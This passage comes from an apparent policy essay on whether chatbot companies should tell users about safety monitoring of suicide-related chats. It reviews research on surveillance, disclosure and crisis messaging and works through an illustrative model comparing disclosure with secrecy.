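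Studies of government surveillance suggest that people may look up sensitive topics less often after discovering monitoring that nobody had told them about. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's revelations about US surveillance of the internet. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects then dropped suddenly. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* found that people also made fewer Google searches for terms that might get them into trouble with the US government. Outside the United States, searches for personally sensitive terms fell too.

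The people in these studies learned about secret monitoring from the news, not from a notice. The findings are therefore better evidence of the harm done by secrecy than of the effects of notices, although critics of disclosure sometimes treat them as a warning about notices. They are also weak evidence about chatbots, because the studies measured total traffic rather than the behaviour of people in distress, and other events can change what people search for.

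Moderation of eating-disorder content provides more evidence of how people respond when they know what triggers a system. Stevie Chancellor and colleagues (2016) studied 2.5 million Instagram posts from communities that promote eating disorders. After Instagram restricted certain tags, users adopted altered versions, which became more elaborate over time. Posts under the altered tags attracted more engagement and contained more signs of vulnerability. Instagram did not have to publish its rules for users to adapt, because they could see which tags had stopped working.

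Withholding details about what triggers the system may therefore delay evasion without preventing it, at least when users can see the consequences. The comparison has limits because these users wanted to find one another and had a community to help them adapt, while Ruth is writing alone and has no audience to reach.

### What chatbot users say about privacy

Kwesi and colleagues studied 354 US adults who used chatbots for emotional support at least monthly. Each participant rated four of nine privacy controls, such as the ability to delete a conversation, on whether the control would make them more willing to talk to a chatbot about a problem like anxiety or low mood.

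Deletion did best among the privacy controls. In their comments, 116 participants (33%) said that privacy controls, particularly deletion, would help them be more honest. But 121 (34%) doubted that the controls would work as promised, and 40 people expressed both views. One participant feared that being too honest about mental health could lead to "the police showing up at your house".

Some controls worried participants just by being offered. An option to stop the company from training its AI on conversations made many participants aware of a risk they had not considered, and it scored lowest for making them feel protected. A notice of safety monitoring could have the same effect. However, the study's statistics compare each control with deletion, so they don't show that the training option was worse than having no control.

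Participants also struggled with technical descriptions. Some thought processing data locally, on the user's device, was a way to make the chatbot faster. The researchers recommend describing what a control means for the user before explaining how it works. A safety notice should likewise state "Staff may read this chat" before it mentions a classifier.

None of the nine controls was a notice of safety monitoring, and participants were imagining a chatbot rather than confiding in one. Cheon and colleagues describe an earlier study of chatbot users that is closer to the question of consequences. It found that people's acceptance of a company sharing their conversations depended on conditions such as informed consent and the removal of identifying details.

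| Evidence | What it can tell a chatbot company | How well it transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues | Stating limits did no worse than silence | Moderately: a real comparison with silence, but teenagers and an imaginary doctor |
| Nowell and Spruill | Detail cost no more than vagueness | Moderately: people predicted what they would disclose |
| Blanchard and Farber; Richards | Why people hide | Well for motives, poorly for how many a notice would deter |
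| Knorr and Ammerman | Hiding is common even after a careful explanation | Well for the setting, but with no secretly monitored group |
| Penney; Marthews and Tucker | Discovering surveillance can change behaviour | Weakly: overall traffic, and a government |
| Chancellor and colleagues | Users can work out triggers for themselves | Weakly for distress, better for trigger details |
| Kwesi and colleagues | Privacy promises can encourage honesty or raise doubts | Moderately: the right users, but no safety notice |

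### A simple model of notice and secrecy

None of these studies randomly assigned chatbot users to see or not see a notice of safety monitoring and then compared what they wrote. A mathematical model can at least show which numbers matter. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from any company.

Suppose that 1,000 users are at risk, that 600 of them would confide in a chatbot they believed to be private, and that the system recognises 80% of those who confide. If nobody knew about the monitoring, the system would reach 480 people. If a notice deterred 10% of the 600, it would reach 432. If the monitoring were kept secret, but 40% of the 600 learned about it anyway from news reports, friends or their own experience, and half of those stopped confiding, it would reach 384.

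| Situation | People who confide | People the system reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Secret monitoring that nobody discovers | 600 | 480 |
| Notice that deters 10% | 540 | 432 |
| Secret monitoring that 40% discover, half of whom stop confiding | 480 | 384 |

The last two rows are the fairer comparison because a company with many millions of users can't expect to keep its monitoring secret from all of them. In those rows, the company reaches 48 more people with the notice than without it. The objection relies on the first two rows, where the company reaches 48 fewer people with the notice.

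Let d be the share of people that a notice deters, k the share that discovers secret monitoring, and h the share of those who then stop confiding. Disclosed monitoring reaches 480 × (1 − d) people, and secret monitoring reaches 480 × (1 − kh). Disclosed monitoring reaches more people when d is smaller than kh, which here is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. The 60% who confide and the 80% whom the system recognises scale both totals equally, so they don't change the break-even point.

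| Share who discover the monitoring | Share of those who stop confiding | Notice reaches more people if it deters fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 40% | 50% | 20% |
| 70% | 50% | 35% |

Secrecy is likely to look best soon after a company starts monitoring, when few people have found out. Its advantage should shrink as users compare experiences and the press reports on cases such as the arrest in Florida. People who discover the monitoring themselves may also react more strongly than people the company told, because they also learn that the company hid it.

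The 1997 trial gives a very rough idea of how many people a notice might deter. Willingness to return to an imaginary doctor fell from 72% to 62%, a drop of about 14%, when the doctor mentioned limits. If a chatbot notice had the same effect, the system would reach about 413 people, still more than the 384 under secrecy. But answers about an imaginary doctor are a poor substitute for data on real users, and the share deterred could be well above 20%.

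The model also shows why notices should treat trigger details differently from consequences. If a notice revealed the triggers, some of the 540 people who still confided might use them to avoid detection. If the system then recognised only 60% of the 540, it would reach 324 people, fewer than under secrecy. The notice would lose its advantage once recognition fell below about 71%. Describing the consequences shouldn't lower the recognition rate this way, because it doesn't reveal what triggers detection.

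A company could measure the immediate effect of a notice by showing different versions to randomly chosen groups of users. If 0.15% of users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week, as OpenAI has estimated, detecting a 10% fall in that share would take about a million users in each group by the usual statistical standards, and ChatGPT has more than a billion users. Such a test would need independent ethical review. It would also miss the slower effect of people discovering secret monitoring, which has to be compared with the effect of the notice.

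### What the model leaves out

Talking has value even if the system never intervenes. Under the notice, 60 people stop confiding, compared with 120 under secrecy. Some may turn to a friend instead, but others may tell nobody. A company that counts only the people its software flags would miss this loss.

The model also leaves out false positives. All 1,000 people in it are at risk, but most of the users a real system flags may not be. A notice could lead a novelist to explain that she is writing fiction, which would prevent a mistaken alert, or to write elsewhere. Both outcomes matter to her, but neither changes how many people at risk the system reaches.

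People may respond to an automated safety message without going on to seek help. Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, tested automated messages that encouraged people to contact crisis services. The tool appeared 221 times to 36 people with recent suicidal thoughts, who responded to it 87% of the time. None reported using a crisis service afterwards. Many thought the services wouldn't help or preferred to manage alone. But in an earlier, larger trial that Coppersmith and colleagues cite, a similar message was associated with a 23% increase in the use of crisis services.

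Contact from a person had modest effects in Knorr and Ammerman's study. When participants' suicidal thoughts were worse than usual, their next score was only 0.27 points lower after a completed check-in than without one, on a scale from 4 to 20. People in an average or better mood reported less happiness and cheerfulness after a check-in than without one. Many participants still remembered the calls as helpful, and the surveys may have come too late to record a brief improvement.

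If an intervention does little, people lose little by missing it, which weakens the case for hiding the monitoring. That case is stronger for interventions that can save a life, such as sending an ambulance after an attempt has begun, but people also most want to know about those in advance. The share of people a notice deters will probably rise with the severity of the intervention it describes, so a company should not assume that notices about a helpline banner and a police visit would deter the same share.

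### When the notice does the harm

A notice could hurt someone even if it doesn't make her hide. A person already ashamed of her thoughts may take an in-the-moment notice as confirmation that something is wrong with her. Six of the 49 people who considered denying their thoughts to Knorr and Ammerman mentioned feelings such as guilt, embarrassment or being a burden. Someone who feels that way might be upset to learn that strangers are spending time on her case.

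Even a standard helpline message can discourage people from answering truthfully. One participant in that study called the automatic reminder about 988 a deterrent because of "strong negative experiences". This was one person's reaction, but most designers would consider such a message harmless.

*Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments* describes interviews in which some participants at high risk said that frequent surveys about suicide had briefly intensified their suicidal thoughts or even started them. The effect faded within hours, and nobody reported that it had led to suicidal behaviour. Studies that measured such effects across groups have not found a consistent pattern. Being asked about suicide is different from learning that a company is monitoring for it, but this evidence is a reason not to repeat a notice after every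 message.

The timing of a notice affects which of these harms it can cause. An in-the-moment notice can make Ruth feel singled out even if it doesn't say she is at risk, whereas a standing notice can't, because every user gets the same one. The company could add to the in-the-moment notice that other people receive the same message and that she isn't causing trouble by talking. Knorr and Ammerman recommend giving participants a similar reassurance before monitoring begins, but they did not test whether it works.

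### Changing what people are afraid of

Better wording can correct an exaggerated fear, but if a company does send the police to people who talk about suicide, no phrasing will reassure someone who dreads that. The company could do more by making its usual response milder and then describing it truthfully. For example, it could ask Ruth what she meant, offer to help her write to her sister, or let her choose a text message over a phone call.

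Clients in Blanchard and Farber's study and participants in Knorr and Ammerman's asked for less threatening consequences more often than for more information. Neither study tested whether milder consequences would have made them more open, and neither provides evidence that saying nothing about consequences would have. People who hide their thoughts from a therapist are usually responding to what they already believe will happen, and a company that doesn't say what it will do leaves that belief in place.

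A milder response, such as a message to the user's sister, could come too late if the user has already begun an attempt and may need an ambulance. A company could reserve a stronger response for that situation and say so in the notice: "Talking about suicide will not by itself lead us to call the police. We may contact emergency services if someone appears to be in the middle of an attempt." OpenAI could publish the first sentence today, but it would have to change its stated practice of not referring self-harm cases to the police before publishing the second.
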